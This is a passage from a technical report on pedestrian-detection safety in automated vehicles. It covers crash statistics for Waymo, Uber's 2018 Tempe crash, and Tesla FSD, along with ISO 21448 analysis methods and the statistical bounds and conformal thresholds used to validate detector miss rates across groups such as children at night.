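Waymo's figures through March 2026 show 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, or 76 fewer. That implies about 82 expected crashes and six actual ones over more than 220 million miles (Quartz, 2026). If we treat the six as a random count and the baseline as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 84% to 97%. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

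Such an average reveals more about a large slice of the crashes than about a small one. Suppose that half of the 82 expected crashes would have happened at night. Even if all six of the fleet's crashes happened at night, that would be 85% fewer than the 41 expected. But suppose that children at night account for 2% of the baseline, or 1.6 expected crashes. A fleet exactly as dangerous to them as human drivers would have a 19% chance of injuring none, so a record of no injuries would not show that the fleet was safer for these children.

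The release notes from Waymo (2025) describe downloadable files with miles by location, crashes with their federal report numbers, and comparisons with the baseline. Researchers can use the report numbers to look up the circumstances of individual crashes, but to calculate a crash rate for a condition such as darkness, they also need the miles driven in that condition. Quartz notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The record therefore provides little evidence about safety on the unlit, fast roads where IIHS found no benefit from AEB.

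IIHS's study of Waymo shows that an overall crash rate can hide a worse result in one city. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Chance could explain much of that difference, because Austin accounted for only 8% of Waymo's miles by June 2026 and probably less during the study period.

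### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system and an operator in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the system's own data. NTSB is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The SUV was travelling at 72 km/h, and its data show these labels and predictions for the woman:

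| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
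| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The system first detected the pedestrian when the SUV was 107 m away, and it tracked an object at her position until the crash. But whenever the system changed the object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the system treated the object as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the system predicted a path from the new positions and an assumed goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was usually to continue along the lane. Neither method predicted that she would walk into the SUV's path.

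Uber's system never labeled the woman a pedestrian. A stable "pedestrian" label might have helped, because the system could then have used her observed speed to predict that she would cross. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing this way.

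At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency. It then did nothing for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but no alarm alerted the operator when it began.

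After a one-second delay, the system sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown. Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. The operator had been looking down for about five seconds while a television show streamed on a phone, and looked up about one second before impact. The SUV hit the woman at 63 km/h.

The recorded speeds and Uber's braking limits allow a rough estimate of each delay's effect. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² but had to build up to this over 1.4 seconds, so it needed about 42 m to stop from 72 km/h. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 47 m away and could still have stopped. By the time the system recognized the emergency, only 22 m were left. The police found that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, so immediate full braking would have stopped it in about 21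 m. Even immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h.

The detector found the woman in time but gave her the wrong label. Each time the label changed, the prediction step estimated her movement incorrectly, and the planner then withheld braking. A benchmark of pedestrian recall would have counted every frame as a miss, while one that accepted any label would have counted nearly every frame as a success. Neither would have revealed that the system lost her earlier positions, because tests of single images can't detect that.

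The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had also switched off Volvo's AEB while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its AEB avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it doesn't show that Volvo's detector would have recognized a woman in a dark coat behind a bicycle at night.

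Uber then removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's AEB on, and made its system keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed. In Uber's simulation, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and prevented the crash. The simulation shows that the changes fix this known case, but not how the software would handle a different unfamiliar case.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

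Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires the driver to supervise it. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one of the four crashes that prompted it, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

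NHTSA's investigation mainly concerns a second component, which should detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, Tesla's FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the collision. In the additional crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

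"Never detected" means the detector missed the object, and "lost track" means the object was on the list and then disappeared from it. NHTSA doesn't say how many crashes were of each kind. Both differ from the Tempe crash, where the object stayed on the list throughout. The late warnings are a separate failure, because a driver who knows the cameras are blinded can still brake for someone the detector has missed. According to Tesla's analysis, an update to the warning component might have affected three of the nine crashes, which suggests it would not have helped in the other six.

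Nine crashes alone cannot give a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, sent on 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked for the miles driven with FSD each month, which would provide a denominator. It also asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Engineers could use those distances to calculate the highest speed at which the car can stop within its detector's range.

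In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, which Chakraborty (2026) notes is a required step before it can seek a recall. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an article by 试驾备忘录 (2026) on the Chinese site Sina, still treated the investigation as open on 5 December, but it is AI-generated and therefore weak evidence. NHTSA has raised concerns about a defect but has not yet established that one exists.

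### What crash records leave out

Investigators of the Tempe crash could tell a wrong label from a miss only because Uber gave NTSB a playback of the sensor data. Police reports contain nothing comparable, so crash statistics can't be used to separate misses and late detections from planning errors. Even federal records of crashes with driver assistance can be uninformative, because parts of the companies' reports are blacked out in the public versions. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes this problem.

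Police reports also rarely describe clothing in detail, and they don't record skin tone. Crash statistics therefore can't show whether detectors miss darker-skinned people more often, or whether the reflective strips that made pedestrian detection fail in two cars on IIHS's track have caused collisions on real roads. The NTSB knew what the woman in Tempe was wearing because the SUV had video cameras.

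Age is more promising, because police normally record it for everyone injured. Researchers could repeat Cicchino's comparison separately for children and adults, which would directly test whether the gap in the benchmark studies affects braking on real roads. But they would need data on many crashes. Suppose AEB prevents 30% of crashes with adults but only 10% of those with children. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 500 crashes involving children, even if they already knew the effect for adults exactly. IIHS's detailed analysis included fewer than 650 crashes with pedestrians of all ages.

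## Safety engineering analysis of triggering conditions

Safety engineers try to find dangerous conditions before a car is released, because they cannot wait for hundreds of crashes involving children to learn whether it brakes for them. The main standard for this work is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a limit in a system's specification or performance that can lead to a hazard under some conditions, such as a detector's frequent failure to detect small figures in poor light.

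### Scope and method of ISO 21448

The cause of a hazard determines whether it falls under ISO 26262, the standard for faults, or ISO 21448. For example, a collision falls under ISO 26262 if it follows the failure of the heater that keeps a camera's window clear, and under ISO 21448 if the heater works but its designers never considered freezing fog.

The newer standard covers emergency systems such as AEB, all levels of driving automation, and misuse a manufacturer could foresee, such as a driver watching a film while the car steers. It excludes deliberate attacks, as well as airbags, stability control and other existing functions for which there are trusted tests.

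The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples here are invented:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | An adult crosses in daylight, and the car stops | Someone carries a cello across the road. Nobody has tried this, but the car would stop |
| Hazardous | Low sun blinds the camera, and engineers have recorded the problem | A certain coat makes the detector miss its wearer, and nobody has noticed |

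The aim is to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous areas. The IIHS clothing test moved one scenario from unknown to known by showing that two cars did not slow for a dummy wearing reflective strips. Engineers can now work on that problem, but no amount of testing can show that the unknown hazardous area is empty.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard's activities as a loop. Engineers first specify the system and its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light in which it is meant to work. They list the ways the vehicle could behave dangerously and set an acceptance criterion, a limit on the risk that may remain. They can drop a behaviour from the analysis only if people can generally control its consequences or it causes no harm.

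Next, engineers look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, the combinations of scene conditions that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. If the risk looks too high, they change the system and repeat the analysis from the beginning, because the change may create new hazards. Otherwise, they test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. They then decide whether the residual risk, which remains after all safety measures, meets the criteria. The manufacturer must also monitor cars in use to check the estimate of residual risk.

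### A child at dusk

Suppose an automated car is allowed to drive at up to 50 km/h past parked vehicles. At dusk, a child in a dark coat steps out from behind a van 20 m ahead and stops in the car's path. In tests, the detector took one second to report a child in these conditions, though it reported an adult in daylight almost at once. As in the earlier examples, the car takes 0.5 s to respond to a report and then brakes at 7 m/s².

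The detector's slow response to small, low-contrast figures is a functional insufficiency. The triggering condition is the combination of dusk, a dark coat, the child's height and a van that hides the child until the last moment. The dangerous vehicle-level behaviour is braking too late, and the hazard is a collision with a person in the car's lane.

One possible change is a lower speed limit. The last column shows how many frames the detector could miss at the start and still leave the car enough time to stop, at 10 frames a second.

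| Speed | Distance covered before the first report | Further distance needed to stop | Result | Missed frames allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 13.9 m | 20.7 m | Hits the child at 50 km/h | None |
| 40 km/h | 11.1 m | 14.4 m | Hits the child at about 32 km/h | 5 |
| 30 km/h | 8.3 m | 9.1 m | Stops 2.5 m short | 13 |

The calculation also shows an insufficiency in the specification. At 50 km/h the car needs 20.7 m to stop, so it would hit the child even if the detector reported the child immediately. A limit of 30 km/h beside parked vehicles at dusk deals with both problems, but it also makes the car depend on recognizing dusk and parked vehicles. If its light sensor registers a street lamp as daylight, the limit won't apply. Engineers therefore have to repeat the analysis after a change.

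To show that the change works, the engineers could hide a child dummy in dark clothes behind a van on a test track and repeat the run at several measured light levels, letting the car control its own speed. They should record when the detector first reports the dummy and whether the car hits it, since a car may stop 10 cm short by luck. Runs with an adult dummy and with a pale coat would show which parts of the triggering condition matter. All these runs test a known scenario, so the engineers would also have to drive on real streets at dusk to look for conditions they haven't thought of.

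A self-driving car can limit its speed at dusk, but automatic emergency braking (AEB) doesn't choose the car's speed. The US standard also requires AEB to work at up to 73 km/h, so a carmaker can't exclude fast driving at dusk from the conditions the system must handle. It would have to improve the detector, add a sensor or make the system brake earlier.

### Tracing causes through the control system

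The example started from a triggering condition that had already been identified. Systems-theoretic process analysis is a method for finding others. Analysts model the car as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback, then look for commands that would be dangerous. In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a driverless car and a single hazard, coming too close to a pedestrian.

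The analysis identified two dangerous behaviours: failing to stop for a person in the lane, and leaving the lane towards a person nearby. It considered what would happen if a controller in the model of the car failed to give a command, or gave it wrongly, too early, too late, or for too long or too short a time. This produced 14 unsafe cases, of which the analysis excluded two that involved mistakes by a remote human operator. In one of the remaining 12, the motion controller gives no braking command.

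For each unsafe command, the researchers worked through the possible causes, such as a wrong estimate of the car's own motion or wrong information from perception. They also distinguished people who had been in the lane for some time from people who suddenly entered it. This produced 103 scenarios that could end in injury or death. In 48 of these, the cause was something like a hardware or communication failure, which ISO 26262 covers. They linked the other 55 to 18 triggering conditions, such as low sun that blinds a sensor. Some conditions could explain more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had as many as 14 possible conditions.

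The method is good at showing where in the system a scene condition could cause problems, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is. The final step also depends heavily on which conditions experts think of. The analysis can lead them to "perception gives wrong information about a person who suddenly enters the lane", but they still have to come up with specific conditions, such as dusk and a dark coat. Graubohm and colleagues kept their list short. For wet weather, they used only a few categories, such as rainfall and a wet road, although ISO 21448 suggests separating rain, sleet, snow, hail and fog.

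Graubohm and colleagues consider the list of dangerous behaviours even more critical, because if experts miss one, they also miss every command and scenario that would have followed from it. Earlier critics complained that the method leads to random brainstorming, but Graubohm and colleagues disagree because the search always starts from specific dangerous commands. This reply is a fair defence of the search through the car's commands, but a much weaker one of the search through weather, clothing and people. They leave open how to check that an analysis was thorough.

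### Scenes that the known conditions do not explain

Recorded data can reveal triggering conditions that experts left off their list. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) began with a Bayesian network that experts drew for a lidar detector, with arrows showing which variables influence which others. In this network, the chance of a miss depended on occlusion, reflections and truncation (part of the object lying outside the sensor's view). Weather affected it indirectly, through the light and the road surface.

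The researchers then used recorded drives to calculate the strength of each link. In a hypothetical case, if the detector missed 200 of 10,000 fully visible objects without reflections, the network would give a miss under those conditions a probability of 2%.

A hypothesis test then identifies surprising outcomes in separate test data. For each object, it takes the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome and calculates the share of training objects whose outcomes were at least as improbable. This share is the p-value, and an object counts as unusual if its p-value is below 5%. Up to about 5% of objects should be unusual by chance alone, so the method flags any scene with a higher share. For example, three unexpected misses in a scene with 20 objects would make 15% of the objects unusual, and experts would review the scene.

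The method flagged 3.68% of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to examine. In one set of 62 scenes with unexpected misses or detections, experts saw a possible new triggering condition in 33. They suggested dense traffic and vehicle size in 20 scenes each. Other suggestions included cars loaded on a trailer and, in eight scenes, mistakes in the labels.

The researchers checked a suggestion by adding it to the network, recalculating the links and counting the flagged scenes again. Adding traffic density reduced the number of flagged scenes by about 25%, so the experts accepted it. Adding whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving increased the number by 29%, so they rejected it. Distinguishing city from motorway driving reduced the number by 4%, which the experts called inconclusive because 863 of about 200,500 data points came from cities.

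A miss is flagged only if the network gave it a low probability. If a detector often misses people half hidden by parked cars, another such miss may not be unusual enough to flag, so nobody would review the scene and notice that the person was a child. When a scene is flagged, an expert has to recognize what is unusual about it, and the researchers can check that feature only if the data include labels for it. Adee and colleagues did not test vehicle size, although it came up as often as traffic density. The equivalent for pedestrians would be height, which might well reveal the gap in detection between children and adults. Motorway data would be of little use for this because hardly anyone walks there.

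### Working backwards from a collision

Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that engineers need to identify triggering conditions. A detector may miss an object because of its background or some noise in the image, and the cause may be impossible to put into words. To prove a suspected cause, engineers would need a second image in which only that cause had changed, and they often can't produce one. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose working out which sequences of misses are dangerous and then measuring how often they occur.

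The STEAM error model adds such sequences to the chain of cause and effect in ISO 21448. The accompanying method, MoSAFE, works backwards from a collision. A model of the car's motion gives the shortest interruption of braking that could cause a crash. The planner's logic shows which tracker errors would cause that interruption, and the tracker's logic shows which misses could cause those errors. The analysis stops at the detector because engineers can't trace a neural network's logic in the same way.

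One study modeled a car approaching a stopped vehicle and predicted that up to 16 consecutive missed frames would be safe. The researchers then tested a real driving system in a detailed simulator, with 100 runs for each number of missed frames. The car never crashed with 23 missed frames, crashed in 17% of runs with 24, and crashed every time with 27. The model was cautious mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could whenever it stopped detecting the obstacle. From these results, the researchers derived a testable limit on the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 consecutive frames.

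The last column of the table for the child at dusk shows a simple version of the same idea. It is dangerous for the detector to miss the child in at least the first 14 frames at 30 km/h, or at least the first six at 40 km/h.

Engineers then estimate how often the dangerous pattern occurs in each slice of the test data. They define the slices by conditions that affect the sensor's input, such as coat colour, and leave out conditions like road friction, which affects braking but not the camera image. This lets them show that children are in danger at dusk before they know whether height, clothing or posture is the cause, though they may still need to know the cause to improve the detector. But if they divide the data by weather and light and not by age, the missed children are hidden in the average for dusk.

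### The SMIRK safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS, a process from the University of York that requires 34 items, such as data specifications and test results.

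When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a camera detector checks whether it is a pedestrian. A second neural network then checks whether the object resembles the training images. If it doesn't, SMIRK does not brake. This second check is meant to stop the car from braking for things like traffic cones.

The top-level requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team identified two hazards. Missing a pedestrian is very likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Braking for no reason can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The team used these hazards to derive numerical requirements for the detector, some of which are listed below. The results are for images that the developers had not used, with the familiarity check switched on.

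| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| At least 93% accuracy within 80 m | 94.4% |
| At most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 m | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m | 0.015% |
| Position correct to within 50 cm | Largest error 12.8 cm |
| No pedestrian missed in more than one frame, in 99% of five-frame sequences | 97.7% |

The last result does not meet the requirement as written. The paper counts it as a pass because the results section uses a looser limit, which allows 3% of sequences to fail. The 93% figure came from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team checked that it was workable for SMIRK but did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions.

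In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity every time and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m away, too close for the car to stop.

The argument is possible because Borg and colleagues deliberately chose a very narrow domain. SMIRK works on single-lane country roads in clear weather, with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. This allowed a program to cover the domain fairly systematically by running eight human figures through 616 combinations of speed, direction and position. The child at dusk is outside this domain because of the light and the parked van.

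SMIRK missed its one child figure, a boy in jeans and a sweatshirt, in only 0.8% of images within 50 m, although its training images included no children. General detectors, which have a much harder task, missed 26% to 44% of children in the real street images described earlier.

Within the domain, SMIRK performed worst on a male road worker, one of three human figures in the test images along with the child and a woman in business clothes. The detector alone missed the worker in 54 images, and adding the familiarity check raised this to 2,600. All the additional misses were within 50 m. The three figures appeared about equally often, so SMIRK missed the worker in 8% to 9% of his images at that range. This is above the 7% limit, which the system meets only on average.

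Borg and colleagues identify children as the most difficult group but do not compare the results for the worker with the limit. The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the familiarity check probably rejected the worker because of his clothes. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it never checks that object again, so a single error can last for the whole approach. SMIRK still avoided the worker in all four simulated encounters that included him.

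### Average criteria and unequal risk

An acceptance criterion per hour or mile can also hide conditions in which the system is dangerous. In ISO 21448's numerical example for AEB, as Betschinske and colleagues explain, the system may brake unnecessarily no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers covered 600 billion km in a year and had 300,000 such collisions, the limit would be one unnecessary braking per 2 million km.

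This criterion does not limit how many pedestrians the detector can miss. A carmaker could meet it by raising the detector's confidence threshold, and the detector would first stop reporting the pedestrians with the lowest confidence scores.

A separate criterion for missed pedestrians would close that gap, but it would usually be an average too. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, defines such a criterion as a minimum probability that the system fulfils its guarantees, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. For groups of pedestrians, the equivalent limit on failures is

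$$\sum_g w_g\,\lambda_g \leq L$$

where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of all encounters, $\lambda_g$ is the failure rate for that group and $L$ is the limit. If the system never fails for anyone else, its failure rate for one group can be as high as $L/w_g$. With a limit of 1%, and children at night making up 1% of encounters, it could fail for every child at night and still pass.

Comparing a fleet with human drivers doesn't solve this. Suppose that over some distance human drivers would injure 90 adults and 10 children, while an automated fleet would injure 36 adults and 20 children. The fleet would injure 44% fewer people but twice as many children. Someone who cares only about the total would release it, since keeping it off the road would leave more people injured. That argument is much weaker if a small change, such as driving more slowly near schools, would protect the children as well.

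Some of the principles that ISO 21448 allows for setting criteria are better suited than average risk to protecting particular groups of pedestrians. One is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably possible, which would require an inexpensive improvement even if the average risk were already acceptable. Engineers must also evaluate the hazardous scenarios they know about, so "child at dusk" would get its own tests if it were on their list, but people in groups that nobody has listed have the least protection.

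Burton mentions the option of requiring errors to be spread equally across classes of input. This would expose a concentration of risk, but a developer could comply by making the detector worse for adults. A maximum failure rate for every group avoids that problem, but someone must decide which groups count and collect enough data on each, which is hardest for the rarest groups.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and the revision of ISO 21448

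A newer ISO document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Czarnecki and Kuwajima, who wrote before its publication, describe it as guidance on deriving safety requirements for AI components, on the quality and completeness of data, and on controlling AI failures. In their scheme, the analysis under ISO 21448 produces a requirement for the detector, such as a maximum rate of dangerous miss sequences in each slice, and ISO/PAS 8800 provides guidance on showing that the detector meets it.

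SMIRK's data requirements, though written under AMLAS, show what completeness can mean in practice. The images had to include pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 m, at speeds from 0 to 15 km/h, and with parts of the body out of view. The data also had to be balanced by age and gender. Children made up 12.5% of the pedestrian figures, close to the 12% of Sweden's pedestrian deaths that involve people under 20. Matching all pedestrian accidents instead of deaths would have raised the share to 27%.

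But the team put every image of the child in the final test set, so the detector trained on none of them. This made the test harder, but it also shows that a balanced collection doesn't guarantee balanced training data. A useful data requirement would set separate minimums for each group in the training and test sets.

ISO is also revising ISO 21448. The German standards body DIN dates the start of the project to 14 October 2025 in *Road vehicles*, and the second edition was a working draft by 3 July 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The draft keeps the 2022 definition of SOTIF, under which only "unreasonable" risks count. Manufacturers must still judge whether a risk that is low on average but high for children is unreasonable when they set their acceptance criteria.

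## Statistical bounds on the remaining risk

A carmaker that sets a maximum miss rate for each group of pedestrians has to show that its detector stays below those rates, but it can test only a limited number of cases. A detector that misses nobody in a test may be excellent or just lucky. Statistical methods can bound how high the true miss rate could plausibly be given the test results, as long as the tested cases resemble those the car will meet on the road.

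### No misses in 299 cases

Let one encounter with one pedestrian be a case, and call it a miss if the detector does not report the person in time for the car to stop. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out miss rates of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough cases to bring this chance down to 5%:

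$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a miss rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the tester needs 299 cases without a miss. For 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995. The required number is close to $3/p$, so a limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many cases.

The test often fails detectors that meet the limit. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a miss. Allowing one miss in 473 cases gives the same confidence and raises that detector's chance of passing to 32%. The tester must choose the plan in advance, however, because, as Betschinske and colleagues point out, extending a test after a disappointing result gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck.

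### A bound for every slice

A single bound over all pedestrians has the weakness of any average, so the tester may want one for each slice. Two age groups, three skin-tone groups, three levels of light and four speed bands make $2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 4 = 72$ slices. With no misses allowed, the numbers are:

| Claim | Cases per slice | Total cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate below 1% | – | 299 |
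| Miss rate below 1% in each slice, at 95% confidence for each | 299 | 21,528 |
| The same, at 95% confidence for all 72 bounds together | 724 | 52,128 |
| Miss rate below 0.1%, at 95% confidence for all 72 together | 7,269 | 523,368 |

The third row uses a Bonferroni correction. Without it, each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a slice that is above the limit, so if all 72 slices were just above the limit, three or four would probably pass. Dividing the 5% by 72 keeps the chance of even one wrong pass below 5%, and $\ln(0.05/72)/\ln(0.99)$ gives 724 cases.

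The company doesn't need the correction if it releases the car only when all 72 slices pass. In that case, 299 cases per slice are enough, because a single bad slice will block the release at least 95% of the time. If the company instead approves the car only for the slices that passed, it needs the correction and the larger number of cases, because some of those slices may have passed by luck.

### Why frames do not count as cases

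At 10 frames a second, a camera collects 300 images of pedestrians in half a minute, but images of the same person are not independent cases. Detector B from the earlier example never reports 4% of people. Suppose it always reports the rest. If a tester films ten people for 30 frames each, there is a 66% chance ($0.96^{10}$) that the detector misses none of them and scores 300 out of 300. A tester who treats the frames as independent will then conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, when it is 4%. With 299 different people, the chance of a perfect score is about 1 in 200,000.

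Survey statisticians use a formula to adjust sample size for correlation. If each encounter supplies $m$ frames and the correlation between results within an encounter is $\rho$, then $n$ frames are equivalent to about $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With 30 frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, 300 frames are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. Results from separate encounters can also be correlated, for example when a school class crosses the road together or a test vehicle passes the same bus stop every morning.

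### What 71 children can show

The eight-detector study described earlier included only 71 children at night. This count can be worked out from the miss rates in *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), one version of that study. For example, Faster R-CNN's miss rate of 33.80% corresponds to 24 children missed out of 71. The daytime miss rates all fit a count of 520 children, and the two counts add up to 591, the total in the paper.

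With $k$ misses in $n$ cases and $\hat p = k/n$, a common 95% interval for the true rate is Wilson's:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

At night, the detector missed 24 of 71 children (33.8%), with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It missed 7.34% of roughly 5,100 adults, with an interval of about 6.6% to 8.1%. The two intervals are far apart, so chance can't explain the age gap at night. It is less certain that darkness makes the detector worse at finding children. It missed 25% of them by day, and if darkness had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

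These images could not support a strong safety claim even for a perfect detector. If it missed none of the 71 children in the night images, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would still be 4.1%. Dividing the children among three skin-tone groups and four speed bands would leave about six in each slice, and detecting all six would give an upper bound of 39%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 children at night, all detected. Only 71 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children at night, so finding 299 at that rate would require labelling about 85,000 people. A statistician could reduce the number needed by assuming, for instance, that darkness has the same effect in every skin-tone group, but the bound would then depend on that assumption.

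### Setting the threshold from data

The calculations so far apply to a detector whose confidence threshold is already fixed. Conformal prediction starts from a target error rate and uses data to find a setting that meets it.

A detection threshold can be set using the confidence scores that the detector gives to 99 pedestrians it did not see in training. For a target miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If the five lowest scores are 0.04, 0.09, 0.15, 0.21 and 0.28, the threshold is 0.28. If the next pedestrian comes from the same source as the first 99, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses them only if their score is below 0.28, which puts it in one of the five lowest places, so the chance of a miss is 5%. This result holds regardless of how the detector works or how its scores are distributed.

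An image can contain several people, and conformal risk control extends the method to such cases. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, use it to set a detector's threshold. Let $L_i(t)$ be the share of people missed in calibration image $i$ at threshold $t$. The method chooses the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{L_1(t) + \dots + L_n(t) + 1}{n+1} \leq \alpha$$

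where $\alpha$ is the target. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everyone in the next image. Here is an invented example with 199 images and a target of 10%:

| Threshold | Sum of the miss shares | Left-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31.0 | 16.0% |
| 0.4 | 24.2 | 12.6% |
| 0.3 | 18.6 | 9.8% |
| 0.2 | 13.4 | 7.2% |

The method picks 0.3 from these four thresholds. Because of the extra 1, the target can never be below $1/(n+1)$, so a 1% target needs at least 99 images, and with exactly 99 the detector must find every pedestrian.

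The definition of $L_i$ determines what the guarantee covers. One measure that Andéol and colleagues use for the threshold step compares only the number of boxes with the number of real objects, so three boxes around lamp posts would get a perfect score in an image with three pedestrians. A safety claim needs a measure that matches boxes to people. Averaging over images also gives a person in a crowd less weight. Missing a child who is alone in an image adds 1 to the sum, while missing a child in a group of ten adds 0.1.

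### Calibrating on rooms

The robot experiment in *Perceive With Confidence* shows why the choice of case matters. A four-legged robot had to cross a room without hitting chairs, using a detector that draws 3D boxes around them. The researchers simulated 400 rooms, each 8 m square with one to five chairs. They ran the detector from 2,000 positions in each room and found how much they had to enlarge its boxes to cover every visible chair from every position. Each room therefore contributed one score, based on its worst view.

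The target of a misdetection in at most 15% of new rooms required enlarging the boxes by 0.73 m. Calibrating on the average over rooms and positions required only 0.02 m. But a robot's planner chooses the route based on the detector's output, rather than at random, and this can take the robot to the positions with the worst views.

With the larger margin, the robot was safe in 27 of 30 trials in real rooms. That is 90%, with a 95% interval of 74% to 97%, which is consistent with the guaranteed 85% but does not prove it. With the smaller margin, the detector marked part of a chair as free space in every trial, and the robot hit a chair in half of them. The real rooms had four to eight chairs, more than most of the simulated rooms, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to them. For a car, the equivalent of a room would be a whole encounter, scored by the detector's worst run of misses. A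 margin of 0.73 m suits a robot moving at up to 0.8 m/s among chairs better than a car passing people on a pavement.

### What the average leaves out

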